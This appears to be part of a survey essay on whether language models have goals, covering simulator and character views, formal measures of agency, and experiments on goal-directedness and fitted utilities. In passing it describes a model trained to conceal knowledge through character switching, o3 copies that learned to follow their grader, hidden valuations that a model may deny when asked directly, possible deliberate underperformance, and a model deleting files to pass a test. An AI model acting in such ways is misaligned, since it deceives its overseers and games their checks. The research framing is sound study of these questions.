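If the Assistant were the only part of the system with goals, knowing those goals would be enough to know the system's objective. Marks and colleagues aren't sure it is the only part with goals, and they describe a range of views.

| View | What has goals besides the Assistant | Do the Assistant's goals explain the system? |
|---|---|---|
| Operating system | Nothing; the network only runs the simulation | Yes |
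| Router | To a limited extent, the mechanism that selects the character | Not always |
| Actor | Another human-like character, who plays the Assistant | Only if the actor stays faithful to the part |
| Shoggoth | The network itself, whose goals may be alien | No |

(A shoggoth is a shapeless monster from the stories of H. P. Lovecraft, which popular drawings show wearing a friendly mask.)

Suppose developers train a model to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to play a character who knows and lies. On the router view, it could instead normally play Alice, whose knowledge runs to 2025, and switch to Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020, whenever the Olympics come up. Neither character lies, and the concealment comes from the rule for switching, so studying what Alice or Bob wants would not reveal it.

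A post-trained network can still write text that has nothing to do with the Assistant. When Claude Opus 4.6 received a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat format, it treated the request as part of a data file and continued the file. This is evidence against the idea that the network pursues its own goals everywhere, since such goals should also appear outside chats.

Some of the Assistant's preferences do appear in text outside the Assistant's turns. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished user message saying that a coin toss would decide whether the task was a probability exercise (heads) or a program for poisoning a city's water (tails). When the model continued the message, it wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Across 50 versions of the message, it gave a substantially higher probability to the outcome with the preferred task, while the base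 model typically stayed near 50%, as an accurate predictor of coin tosses would.

This result supports critics who think that the distinction between network and character stops being useful after post-training. Shanahan and colleagues, whose account is about base models, warned in 2023 that reinforcement learning might break down this distinction. If the Assistant's preferences influence even what the model predicts a coin will do, they are no longer confined to one speaker, and one could attribute them to the network, as one would for an ordinary trained agent. Defenders can answer that the character's traits have spread to the rest of the simulation, or that the model now predicts that stories will turn out as the Assistant would like. The coin toss can't show which of these explanations is right, and Marks and colleagues don't claim that it does.

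Reinforcement learning can produce goal-directed behaviour without characters. Networks that started from random parameters have learned to play chess, shogi and Go at a superhuman level without imitating human games. But a language model already has characters when post-training begins, and adapting one of them is probably easier than learning to pursue goals from scratch. Some studies have found features that appear only after post-training. In one study, these made up under 1% of all features, though even a small share could strongly affect behaviour.

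More reinforcement learning gives a network more opportunity to learn something that doesn't come from any character. The o3 copies that increasingly followed their grader may be an example, or they may have been playing a character who cares about grades. Marks and colleagues say that their account did not seem to become less accurate during 2025, when developers greatly expanded post-training. They expect it to be less reliable for models trained on tasks unlike anything in human writing, such as running hundreds of factories from raw sensor data. Even these models may start from a character, because newer base models were trained on a lot of text about earlier AI assistants.

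## Tests for when an objective explains what a system does

Accurate prediction, an implied reward, the post-training reward and a character's goals can each describe some of what a language model does. Every behaviour fits some reward function, so a good fit doesn't show that a description explains the behaviour. The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed a stricter standard, attributing goals to a system when doing so predicts its behaviour better than describing its mechanism does.

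### The intentional stance

Taking Dennett's *physical stance* means predicting a thing's behaviour from the laws of physics and what the thing is made of. Taking his *intentional stance* means treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, and predicting that it will do what makes sense given them.

Orseau and colleagues discuss three of Dennett's examples. The physical stance clearly works better for a falling stone, because anyone who claims that the stone wants to reach the ground still has to explain why it follows a parabola, which can be derived directly from Newton's laws. The two stances work about equally well for a thermostat. The intentional stance works better for a game-playing computer, and here Orseau and colleagues use the policy network of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which plays at a high level even without searching ahead. A mechanical description of this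 network would consist mostly of a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers, but "it wants to win at the game of go" is short and predicts a lot.

Like a language model, the policy network is a fixed function that outputs probabilities, in its case over moves from the current position. So neither fixed parameters nor the absence of explicit search rules out the intentional stance. But nearly everything the Go network does serves one goal that can be stated in a few words, and nobody has found such a goal for everything a language model writes.

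Which stance works better also depends on the observer. Someone with a copy of the Go network can run it and predict every move exactly, so assuming it has a goal doesn't improve their predictions. A human opponent can't do that, and will predict much better by assuming that the network is trying to win.

### Agents and devices

Orseau and colleagues turn the two stances into competing statistical models. The input is a record of what a system received and what it did. A *device* description states directly how the system responds to each input. An *agent* description names a goal, and its predictions come from calculating the best actions for that goal and allowing for some mistakes. Averaging over many devices gives the record one probability, $M_d$, and averaging over many agents gives it another, $M_g$. If both kinds of description start at even odds, Bayes' rule gives

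$$P(\text{agent} \mid \text{record}) = \frac{M_g}{M_g + M_d}.$$

They tested this on a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device responds only to its last move and to what is in front of it. There are 24 such situations, which allow about $10^{14}$ different deterministic devices. An agent takes the shortest route to one of the balloons, except when it makes a mistake. The table gives the negative log-likelihood (the log-loss summed over the whole record), so lower is better.

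| What the triangle does | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Follows the walls | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Takes 66 steps to a balloon that is 36 steps away | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Heads for one balloon, then for another | 64.5 | 30.3 if goals can switch, 92.1 if not |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

Small differences in these figures mean large differences in the odds. For the straight path, the agent description is better by 6.85, which makes it about 940 times as probable as the device description. The test also classifies the 66-step path as an agent's, because the balloon is hard to reach by accident.

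The method only compares the two descriptions it is given. For the random walk, it gives "device" a probability of 0.92, but guessing each of the four moves with equal probability would score 138.6, which is better than either description. The result also depends on which goals are listed. The only goals in this test were the balloons, though one might also say that the wall-following triangle wants to avoid walls.

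### A goal that changes with every prompt

The triangle that switches from one balloon to another is the example closest to a base model, which may write as a car dealer in one text and a burglar in the next. If the agent description allows only one goal for the whole record, the device description fits better, with a score of 64.5 against 92.1. If the goal can change, the agent description fits much better.

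In Orseau and colleagues' method, switching goals at step $t$ adds a penalty of about $\ln(t+1)$ for the timing, plus the logarithm of the number of goals. At step 20, with four balloons, the penalty is 3.0 + 1.4 = 4.4 nats. An agent description can still score well with a few switches, but not with one at every step.

A base model could be given far more than four goals, so specifying a new one would take more information. Suppose it takes 30 nats, and knowing the goal then improves the prediction of each token by 0.1 nats over the best device description. The agent description would be the better one overall after 300 tokens. The same base model would therefore look like an agent in long negotiations and like a device in one-line replies.

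One can usually infer the goal from the prompt, so one could also describe the model as having a single permanent goal of doing whatever the character in the prompt would want done. Under this description, the model never switches goals. Orseau and colleagues allow this because their utility functions can depend on the whole history. But a full statement of this goal would be far longer than "win at Go", because it must explain how to infer a goal from any prompt, which is a large part of what the model learned in training.

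It is also unclear what device a language model should be compared with. A device with 24 situations can't write a sentence, so almost any other description would predict text better. In the most general version of their method, Orseau and colleagues use every possible computer program as a device, including the language model's own program, and give shorter ones more weight, as in AIXI. A language model with a billion 16-bit parameters would take about 11 billion nats to specify, but after that no other description could beat its predictions. A goal-based description that did worse by 0.1 nats per token would lose its advantage after about 110 billion tokens, so the result could depend on how much text somebody had collected. The set of all programs also includes ones that plan towards goals. Orseau and colleagues note that describing an agent as a device therefore adds at most a fixed number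 of nats, which blurs the distinction they set out to draw.

### Whether a system would adapt

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) raises two objections to this approach. First, if a system makes only one yes-or-no choice, the description of its behaviour is already too short for a goal to shorten. Second, a record contains only what a system did, so something could fit a goal by accident. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is optimal for stopping the water, but it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

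Kenton and colleagues therefore define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects on the world. In their example, a mouse stands in the middle of three squares and can go left or right. The floor is icy, so it ends up where it meant to go with probability 0.75 and on the opposite side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. If the mouse goes right, it gets the cheese with probability

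$$0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.70,$$

and if it goes left, with probability 0.30. Now suppose that the ice gets worse, and the mouse slips to the opposite side 75% of the time. Going left becomes the better choice. A mouse that wants cheese and has had time to learn about the ice will switch to going left, but a mouse that goes right out of habit will not.

The test requires a list of variables, here the mouse's choice, its position and whether it gets the cheese. Experimenters change how each variable depends on the others, give the system a chance to learn about the change, and record whether its behaviour changes. An algorithm then uses the results to identify which variables are decisions and which are objectives, and can distinguish an objective from a means to it. The mouse responds to changes in the ice only if its position affects whether it gets the cheese. Its response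 to the cheese doesn't depend on any further effect, so the cheese is the objective.

Under this definition, a thermostat isn't an agent. If somebody replaces the heater with a cooler, the thermostat will still turn the cooler on when the room is cold. Its designers would have built it differently had they known about the cooler, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent. In reinforcement learning, they likewise count the training process as an agent, because it would produce a different policy in a different environment, but the policy is generally not an agent once training has ended.

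The process that trains a base model adapts to how its predictions are scored. Suppose one token follows a passage 70% of the time and another follows it 30% of the time. Training with log-loss produces a network that reports those probabilities. If developers instead gave one point for each correct guess, training would produce a network that always guessed the more common token. But if they fed the network's predictions back into the text it has to predict next, ordinary prediction training would still not adjust for a prediction's effect on later text. By this test, the training process has the objective of predicting text accurately, but not of making text easier to predict.

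Reinforcement learning adapts to much more, because its rewards depend on the effects of what the model writes. If two tool calls swapped functions, retraining would teach the model to swap them too. It would also adapt the model to changes in the people who rate answers. Kenton and colleagues discuss a similar case, a content recommender scored by how many clicks a model of the user predicts. An earlier analysis had concluded that such a system has no incentive to change users' opinions. But if developers built the user model from past clicks, a change in how people react to content would change the predicted clicks and therefore the recommendations. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the system can then influence people in a goal-directed way. A reward model built from human ratings has the same structure. If flattery pleased raters less, the reward model would score it lower, and training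 would produce a less flattering assistant.

### Telling a frozen model what has changed

After training, a language model's parameters are as fixed as a thermostat's threshold. If someone secretly swaps the functions of the "save" and "delete" tools, the model's first call will go wrong. But if the prompt describes the swap, or an error message reveals it after the first call, the model may use the other tool.

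Whether this counts as adapting depends on what one calls the policy. The model's behavior in this conversation has changed, for a reason that concerns the effects of its actions, but the full rule that maps every possible history to a next token has not. Kenton and colleagues say that people count as agents because they usually adapt when someone informs them of a change, for instance in ordinary language. One could also describe a person by a fixed rule that maps everything they have ever heard to what they do next. If adapting to a warning is enough for people, a model that correctly uses the warning about the tools passes the test for that change.

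One such pass isn't strong evidence of an objective. A thermostat with a switch marked "heater" and "cooler" also adapts when someone tells it what is connected, because its designer anticipated that change. The evidence would be stronger if a model coped with many changes that its training couldn't have covered, and if all its adjustments served the same outcome. Højmark and colleagues ran something close to this test when they changed what copies of o3 believed about their grader. Whether the late copy usually kept its promise depended on what it had learned the grader rewarded. But they taught it this through further training, so the result doesn't show how the model would respond to the same information in a prompt.

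This kind of test can also separate goals that always coincided in training. For example, moving the coin separated the goal of reaching it from the goal of running to the right, and the game-playing agent ran to the right.

### How much a goal improves prediction

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) replaces the yes-or-no definition of an agent with a number, which can account for a mouse that usually, but not always, goes towards the cheese. This number, called *maximum-entropy goal-directedness* (MEG), is how much better one can predict a system's actions by assuming it pursues a given goal than by guessing at random.

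The calculation needs the system's policy or a record of its behaviour, a way to try out other policies in the same environment, and a utility function $U$. The assumed agent may be good or bad at pursuing $U$. For each level of success, the calculation takes the most random policy that achieves it, so that it assumes nothing about the agent except how well it does. In a Markov decision process, these are the policies $\pi_\beta$ that maximise $U$ plus a bonus for randomness, where a larger $\beta$ means a smaller bonus. If the system chooses among $|A|$ actions at each step, its score is

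$$\text{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_\beta\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t \left(\ln \pi_\beta(a_t \mid s_t) - \ln \frac{1}{|A|}\right)\right].$$

In MacDermott and colleagues' example, cheese is on the left or the right with equal probability, and a mouse that can tell where the cheese is goes towards it 80% of the time. The assumption that the mouse wants cheese and succeeds 80% of the time predicts its moves with an average log-probability of 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50. Guessing gives −0.69, and the mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score the maximum of 0.69, and one that moved at random would score 0. A mouse that always ran away from the cheese would also score 0.69, because its moves are just as predictable from the cheese's position. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could make this last score negative.

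A model's behaviour doesn't determine the size of the randomness bonus, which is a problem for implied rewards. MEG solves this problem by using the best $\beta$. Doubling every utility leaves MEG unchanged, because halving $\beta$ then gives the same predictions. A system always has zero MEG for anything it can't affect.

Policies score lower when the goal is easy to achieve. MacDermott and colleagues tested policies on a small grid with a cliff, wind and a goal square, then extended the goal over more and more squares. The best policy's score for reaching the goal fell because more policies could reach it. But when the utility function was chosen as part of the calculation, the score stayed high, because the best policy always went to the nearest goal squares and so looked like the policy of an agent that wanted only those squares.

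### Choosing what to measure in a language model

MEG depends heavily on the choice of variables. A mouse that always goes left, wherever the cheese is, scores 0 for the goal of getting cheese and 0.69 for the goal of being on the left. With a flexible enough set of utility functions, any deterministic policy gets the maximum score for a goal that concerns only its own actions. MacDermott and colleagues therefore say that it would not be very insightful to measure how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it outputs. Such a goal is another form of the stepwise implied reward. Measuring outcomes beyond the model's own text, such as whether a program runs or a buyer signs a contract, avoids this problem.

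The model's instructions also need to be among the variables. Suppose a model can either praise or criticise a car. Half of its users ask it to help sell the car, the other half ask it to put the buyer off, and it always does what it is told. For any goal that concerns only the sale, the model scores 0, because it causes and prevents sales equally often. If the goal may depend on the instruction, the model scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options. MEG can therefore give a high score to a model whose aims change with every prompt, as long as the researcher knows to include the prompt among the variables.

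The maximum score also depends on what counts as an action. If each of 1,000 tokens is a decision and the vocabulary is 100,000, the maximum is about 11,500 nats, and much of the difference between the model and random guessing is spelling and grammar. If the only decision is whether to praise or criticise the car, the maximum is 0.69 nats, so scores from the two set-ups can't sensibly be compared.

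A low score can mean that the researchers measured the wrong thing, and MacDermott and colleagues describe MEG as a measure of the evidence that a set of variables provides. A high score does not identify the right goal either, since MEG covers only the situations the system encountered. During training, the agent that ran to the right would have scored well for collecting coins. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that interventions like those of Kenton and colleagues might separate true goals from ones that merely coincide with them.

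### Dependence on the observer

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In one example, a mouse searches a grid with no cheese. No route is better than any other, so a mouse looking for cheese is indistinguishable from one wandering at random. In another, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes.

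These examples show that some environments can't reveal a goal, but the goal may still be measurable elsewhere, such as by putting the mouse in a grid that contains cheese. MEG gives a score of zero in an environment without cheese, and MacDermott and colleagues already say that a lack of evidence for a goal doesn't imply that the goal is absent.

Rajcic and Søgaard's point about how finely to specify a goal is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or anything that relieves its hunger. Each new experiment rules out some of these goals, but one can always add another condition to the goal. The same problem arises with a chat assistant, which might want to help users, satisfy them or get good ratings. Rajcic and Søgaard also point out that a mouse with a rival has to anticipate the rival, which is also anticipating the mouse. The calculations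 for such cases, which include conversations, grow exponentially with the number of possible decisions. In their view, a measured score shows only how well a formal model fits the system.

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, define agency as a system's capacity to steer outcomes toward a goal, and argue more generally that any measurement of it depends on the choice of a frame of reference. All the tests so far depend on such choices. Orseau and colleagues had to choose a list of devices and goals, Kenton and colleagues had to decide whether to include the training process, and MacDermott and colleagues had to decide which outcomes to count.

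MEG depends on how we define the system's boundary, actions and outcomes, but it isn't arbitrary. Two people who agree on these definitions will calculate the same MEG for the same model, just as two people will agree on a passenger's speed once they specify whether it is relative to the train or the track. Many disagreements about whether a language model is an agent may come from leaving these definitions unstated. For example, one person may mean the network and another the full system with its tools.

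### Living up to one's own norms

Some philosophers want a definition of agency that depends less on what is useful to an observer. In 2009, Xabier Barandiaran and colleagues proposed three conditions for agency. An agent must produce or maintain itself and so distinguish itself from its surroundings (*individuality*). It must have norms that come from its own need to keep existing (*normativity*). It must also be the source of its interaction with the environment, which it regulates according to those norms (*interactional asymmetry*).

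A bacterium swimming towards sugar meets all three conditions. Its metabolism builds its membrane and its other parts, so sugar is good for it and poison is bad, whatever anyone else wants. It changes its own movement to get more sugar. The last condition is needed because of cases like a hospital patient in a nurse's care, where the nurse's actions serve the patient's norms but the patient isn't the one acting.

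Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, apply these conditions to ChatGPT and similar models and conclude that they are not autonomous agents. A language model fails the individuality condition because it depends on people, not its own activity, to build and maintain it. It is also unclear whether the individual would be the text, the network or the hardware. The model fails the normativity condition because its loss function and rewards come from outside, and nothing it does puts its existence at risk. The verdict on the last condition is less definite. A model responds to prompts, but the text it writes becomes its own input, and tools and memory make it more of a source of its own behaviour.

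Barandiaran and Almendros also point out that models fail to detect their mistakes unless someone prompts them. This is weaker evidence than the rest because, as they report, developers now often build self-evaluation into reasoning models. Their main argument doesn't depend on it, since a much more capable model with the same origin and upkeep would still fail the first two conditions.

These conditions still depend partly on the observer. Abel and colleagues argue that each of the essential properties in the 2009 account is frame-dependent. Individuality is an easy example for a language model, since whether stored notes belong to the system or its surroundings depends on where somebody draws the boundary.

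### New goals from experience

van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, look for a criterion that humans and higher animals meet but that doesn't require life or consciousness. Their agents are systems that things can be "up to". What an agent does depends on its accessible history, its repertoire of possible actions and its environment, and its actions change all of these in turn. It must also develop new goals while pursuing the ones it started with. A capuchin monkey that has learned to crack food open with a stone may then try to crack open every object it finds.

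Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil conclude that language models are not agents yet, based on systems from the time of GPT-4. One of these, Coscientist, used a language model to search the web and run chemical reactions in a real laboratory. They consider it more of a tool, because people set its task and told it how to use its equipment. Characters in a 2023 simulation by Park and colleagues came closer to being agents. Each remembered its own experiences and used them to plan, and its actions changed its surroundings. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil think one could call these characters genuine agents inside the simulation, but they doubt that the design would work in the open world, because the characters sometimes retrieved the wrong memories or made up events.

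Better memory and longer independent operation could change this verdict, so it is more likely to go out of date than Barandiaran and Almendros's. The requirement that a system form new goals is the hardest part to apply. A coding system told to fix a program may decide to write its own tests, and it has then formed a new aim to serve an old one, much as the monkey did. The criterion doesn't specify how long a new aim must last or how far it may depend on the original instruction, so it is unclear whether this one is enough.

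An earlier paper by van Lier, *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency*, gives a reason to prefer strict definitions. The philosophers Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders define an agent so broadly that, by their own account, an earthquake is as much an agent as a person is. Calling something an agent then tells us little more than calling it a cause. The paper treats ChatGPT as the dependent part of a *collaborative agent*, because a user has to write the prompts and correct the results. This description fits a chat better than a long task with tools, and van Lier and Muñoz-Gil later accepted that some systems can finish a task with little or no human intervention once it has started.

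### Two questions about agency

People who accept all these stricter verdicts can still attribute goals to a system to predict what it will do. A chess program doesn't maintain itself and didn't choose to want checkmate, but its opponent should still assume that it is trying to win. Barandiaran and Almendros accept that language models can comfortably count as agents on a computational view of the mind, which they reject, but they deny that a model has purposes of its own. Whether attributing a purpose to the model helps predict its behaviour is a separate question, and where a goal came from doesn't determine how persistently a system pursues it.

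The stricter criteria matter more for how people should treat a system. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil say that we rely on machines but trust agents, and that a system with only some agent-like qualities should still have fail-safes. For safety, though, people need to predict what a system will do even if they haven't settled whether its goals are its own, because a model that deletes files to pass a test does the same harm whether the goal was its own or its developer's.

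## What has been measured in language models

Most experiments on language models test something narrower than whether a model has an objective. In the simplest experiments, researchers write a goal into the prompt and observe how well the model pursues it. Failure is hard to interpret, because a model that builds the wrong tower of blocks may have pursued the goal only weakly, or it may be bad at measuring blocks.

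### Whether models use the abilities they have

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate these two explanations. They define goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use its resources and abilities to achieve a given goal. Under this definition, a model that fails at a task is still fully goal-directed if it did as well as its abilities allow.

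One study tested language models in a text-based world with three to five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm tall. In one task, the model had to build the highest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure any block any number of times, but each reading had a random error of about 10%. Averaging four readings halves the typical error, so a model that is trying to build the best tower should measure each block more than once.

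The researchers first asked each model only to estimate the height of a single block, and recorded its errors. They then simulated a builder that makes the same errors and always uses the two blocks it believes to be tallest. The model's score compares its own towers with the simulated builder's and with towers built at random:

$$\text{GD} = \frac{\text{actual height} - \text{random height}}{\text{simulated height} - \text{random height}}.$$

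Suppose the blocks are 10, 9, 7 and 6 cm tall. Two blocks picked at random add up to 16 cm on average. If the simulated builder averages 18.8 cm and the model averages 18.1 cm, the model's score is (18.1 − 16)/(18.8 − 16) = 0.75. The tallest possible tower is 19 cm, but the score doesn't penalize the model for the last 0.2 cm because it can't measure the blocks accurately enough to average more than 18.8 cm.

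In March and April 2025, Everitt and colleagues ran this and three similar tasks on eight models: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The versions date from 2024 and early 2025 and are all now several generations old. Most were not fully goal-directed, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was only the first step of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take multiple measurements, and then built a poor tower without measuring again. In another, it measured the two tallest blocks four times each and built the best tower.

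Models with greater ability did not always score higher on goal-directedness. In a task where moves sometimes went wrong and irrelevant Wikipedia passages interrupted the work, no model performed perfectly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash still scored very high on goal-directedness because they built towers as well there as when building was their only task. The GPT-4 models were almost perfect at building in isolation but no better than the others in the larger task, which lowered their scores.

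A longer text can also make a model perform worse, whatever it is trying to do. To check whether this explained the results, the researchers led the Gemini models through the subtasks one by one in a single conversation. The models generally did better than when they had to organise the same work themselves, so length wasn't the whole explanation. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers a little, but they remained well below what its measuring ability allowed.

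The method assumes that a model does its best on the short tasks, so a model that made half an effort at everything would look fully goal-directed. A model may also hold back effort to serve another objective, since post-training may have taught the models to keep their answers short and finish quickly. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that they measured only pursuit of the goal in the prompt. A model that scores 0.75 is therefore not necessarily less of an agent, because it may be trying both to build a tall tower and to keep the conversation short.

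Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that anyone can measure goal-directedness objectively, but they grant that taking ability into account could in theory solve one of their puzzles, a stone that craves cheese. The stone can't move, so its actual, random and best possible results are all the same. The formula then gives an undefined score, 0/0, which seems right for a stone.

### Changing the maze

A model can also do well at a task out of habit. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), Arghal, Chen and colleagues tested for this by changing the environment. They asked GPT-OSS-20B, an open model OpenAI released in 2025, to reach a goal square on a grid drawn in text, one move at a time. The grids ranged from 7×7 to 15×15 squares and from open floors to full mazes.

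The model's moves were optimal 97.3% of the time on the smallest grids, 78.7% on the largest, and 66.6% in the full mazes. Reflecting or rotating each grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no statistically significant difference. A model that had only learned to go right, like the game-playing agent that ignored the moved coin, would have done much worse on the reflected grids.

They also added keys and doors. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When they removed the door but left the key, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs. Only about 3% of its moves were mistakes, but three quarters of those mistakes took it towards the key. In another grid with two equally short routes, it took the one with a useless key 67.3% of the time.

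Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model has learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that the goal in the prompt doesn't fully suppress this association. A predictor of game records would have the same bias, because players in such records usually pick up keys. The model therefore behaves mostly like an agent with the goal it was given, but with a small bias towards keys.

### Reading a goal inside the network

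The mistakes in large mazes raise the problem of ability again, because an agent that is wrong about where the walls are can take a bad route while trying its best to reach the goal. To find out what the model "believed" about the grid, Arghal and colleagues trained *probes*, small classifiers that predict something about the input or output from a network's internal activity. Their probe took the activity from just before the model began its written reasoning, along with the coordinates of a square, and predicted whether that square held the agent, the goal, a wall or open floor.

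The probe was correct about 70% of the time. It usually placed the agent and the goal within two squares of their true positions, but it was much less accurate for walls. A simpler probe that could only compute a weighted sum of the signals was 39.1% accurate on grids where the first probe was 75.7% accurate. The model's activity therefore contains the information, but extracting it takes more than a weighted sum.

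Arghal and colleagues then found that, on average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were optimal on the decoded map. This supports the idea that many failures come from the model representing the grid inaccurately. But some of these matches would occur by chance, since on an open floor two of the four possible moves often bring the agent closer to a target. Overall, the model's moves also fit the real grid better than the decoded map, at about 87% against 82.5%. Arghal and colleagues think this is because their map assigned the agent and the goal to one square each, while the model represented their positions less precisely. Allowing several candidate squares explained more of the moves, but it also made a match easier.

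Reasoning changed what the probes could find. The map's accuracy fell from 75% before the model reasoned to 60% afterwards. A second probe, which predicted the model's coming moves, showed a different pattern:

| What the probe had to predict | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Contents of each square | 75% | 60% |
| The next move | 41.5% | 66.5% |

Before reasoning, the same probe predicted all of the first five moves correctly in 7.3% of runs, a higher rate than after reasoning. Random guessing would succeed about 0.1% of the time, but this is a weak baseline because routes through a grid aren't random sequences of moves. The results suggest that the network starts with a rough representation of the grid and a route, and that reasoning narrows this down to the next step.

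As with the rhyming couplets, a probe can find information that the network doesn't use. Arghal and colleagues therefore replaced the model's internal activity with activity from a grid in which the agent or the goal was somewhere else. Replacing it at a single layer, at the positions where the probes had worked, had no effect. The model's moves changed only when they replaced it at every layer, either where the model reads the grid or just before it writes its move. Replacing it where the model reads the grid is close to giving the model a different prompt. So these experiments don't establish that the decoded map or route caused the model's moves.

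Even a causal map wouldn't be a goal, because the position of the goal square is a fact about the input, and a model that had to avoid that square would need to represent it just as well. By Andreas's test, this representation is closer to a belief than a desire. A more direct experiment would compare the model's activity when it is prompted to reach a square and when it is prompted to avoid it, and look for a difference that is the same on every grid.

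Rajcic and Søgaard think that the search for such signals may be misguided. Different systems can implement the same goal in different ways, so a probe that works on one may fail on another. Part of a goal can also lie outside the system. For example, a mouse with no concept of cheese can find cheese by looking for something yellow. Rajcic and Søgaard also trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and trained classifiers to tell from a network's parameters which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance.

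This is a good reason to doubt that anybody will build a universal goal detector. It is weaker evidence against probes like those of Arghal and colleagues, which measure activity rather than parameters, and only within one network. A signal for "reach this square" in GPT-OSS-20B would still be informative about that model even if every other model represented the goal differently.

### Fitting a utility function to choices

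The goal in these experiments came from the prompt. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for preferences that the prompt did not specify. They collected 500 descriptions of possible states of the world, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They showed a model two descriptions at a time, asked which it would prefer, and told it to answer only "A" or "B". They tested 18 open and 5 proprietary models of very different sizes.

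Models sometimes choose an option because of its position, so the researchers asked each question in both orders and combined the answers. A model that always answered "A" would therefore appear indifferent between all the outcomes.

To fit a utility function, they gave each outcome $x$ an average utility $m_x$ and a variance $v_x$, which allows for inconsistent answers. The probability that the model prefers $x$ to $y$ is then

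$$\Pr(x \text{ over } y) = \Phi(d), \qquad d = \frac{m_x - m_y}{\sqrt{v_x + v_y}},$$

and the function $\Phi$ turns the distance $d$ on the bell curve into a probability. Software adjusts the averages and variances until these probabilities match the model's answers as closely as possible.

Suppose three outcomes have average utilities of 1.0, 0.4 and −0.2, and each has a variance of 0.18. For every pair, the square root of the summed variances is 0.6. The first outcome beats the second with probability $\Phi(1)$, or 84%, and the second beats the third equally often. The first should therefore beat the third with probability $\Phi(2)$, or 98%. If the language model usually picks the third over the first, no choice of utilities will fit all its answers well.

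A fitted utility function is more informative than an implied reward, which exists for every model, because the fit has only 1,000 numbers to account for the 124,750 possible pairs of 500 outcomes. To be coherent in this sense, a model must have definite preferences that stay the same when the order of the options changes, those preferences must not be circular, and the fitted utilities must predict choices that weren't used in the fit.

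Larger models did better on all of these. Answering by coin toss would produce circular preferences in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, but the largest models produced them in fewer than 1%. Larger models also valued gambles more consistently, rating a 50% chance of $100 close to the average of the utilities of $100 and nothing. In 20 small scenarios, the value that larger models gave a state depended more on where it was likely to lead. This pattern disappeared when the researchers made the links between states unrealistic.

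In the best-known result, Mazeika and colleagues measured how models value lives in different countries. For each country, they fitted the utility of saving $N$ people with a curve of the form $a \ln N + b$. If two countries' curves both have $a = 1$ and the first country's curve is 2.3 higher, one life there is worth ten in the second, because $\ln 10$ is about 2.3. By this method, OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in 2024, valued one life in Japan about as much as ten in the United States. This rate never appeared in the model's output, and the researchers report that its answers to direct questions may deny such a preference.

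Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in language models in a meaningful sense. But answers can fit a single scale for other reasons. A model that knows the heights of mountains will also answer consistently when asked which of two is higher, and this doesn't show that it wants mountains to be high. In addition, an objective in the standard model ranks outcomes that the agent's actions help to bring about, whereas the models' answers did not help to bring about the outcomes they chose.

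The researchers offer two kinds of evidence that the utilities do more. Probes could predict an outcome's utility from the internal activity of larger models, although this again doesn't show that the models use it. When asked open questions, such as which painting from a museum they would save from a fire, the largest models named the option with their highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. The ranking therefore carries over to another way of asking, but the choices are still hypothetical.

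### Better versions of the same outcome

A model that prefers one outcome to another should also prefer an improved version of the first outcome to the second. Ajavi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, used this to test whether models' preferences extend beyond the outcomes listed by Mazeika and colleagues. They took 100 of those outcomes and wrote three worse and three better versions of each. An invented example might range from newspapers that need a permit for every issue to newspapers that no official can censor. They asked models to compare all seven versions with 30 other outcomes, repeating each question 20 times.

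A coherent model should choose the press outcome at least as often with each improvement. If the seven rates are 0.10, 0.20, 0.35, 0.50, 0.48, 0.75 and 0.90, the model fails because the rate drops from 0.50 to 0.48 at the fifth version. The table shows how many sequences of seven rates never dropped, for some of the 16 set-ups tested.

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) | 76.0% | 80.1% |
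| GLM-4.5 (2025) | 79.5% | 70.7% |
| GPT-5.4 (2026) | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini (2026) | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano (2026) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
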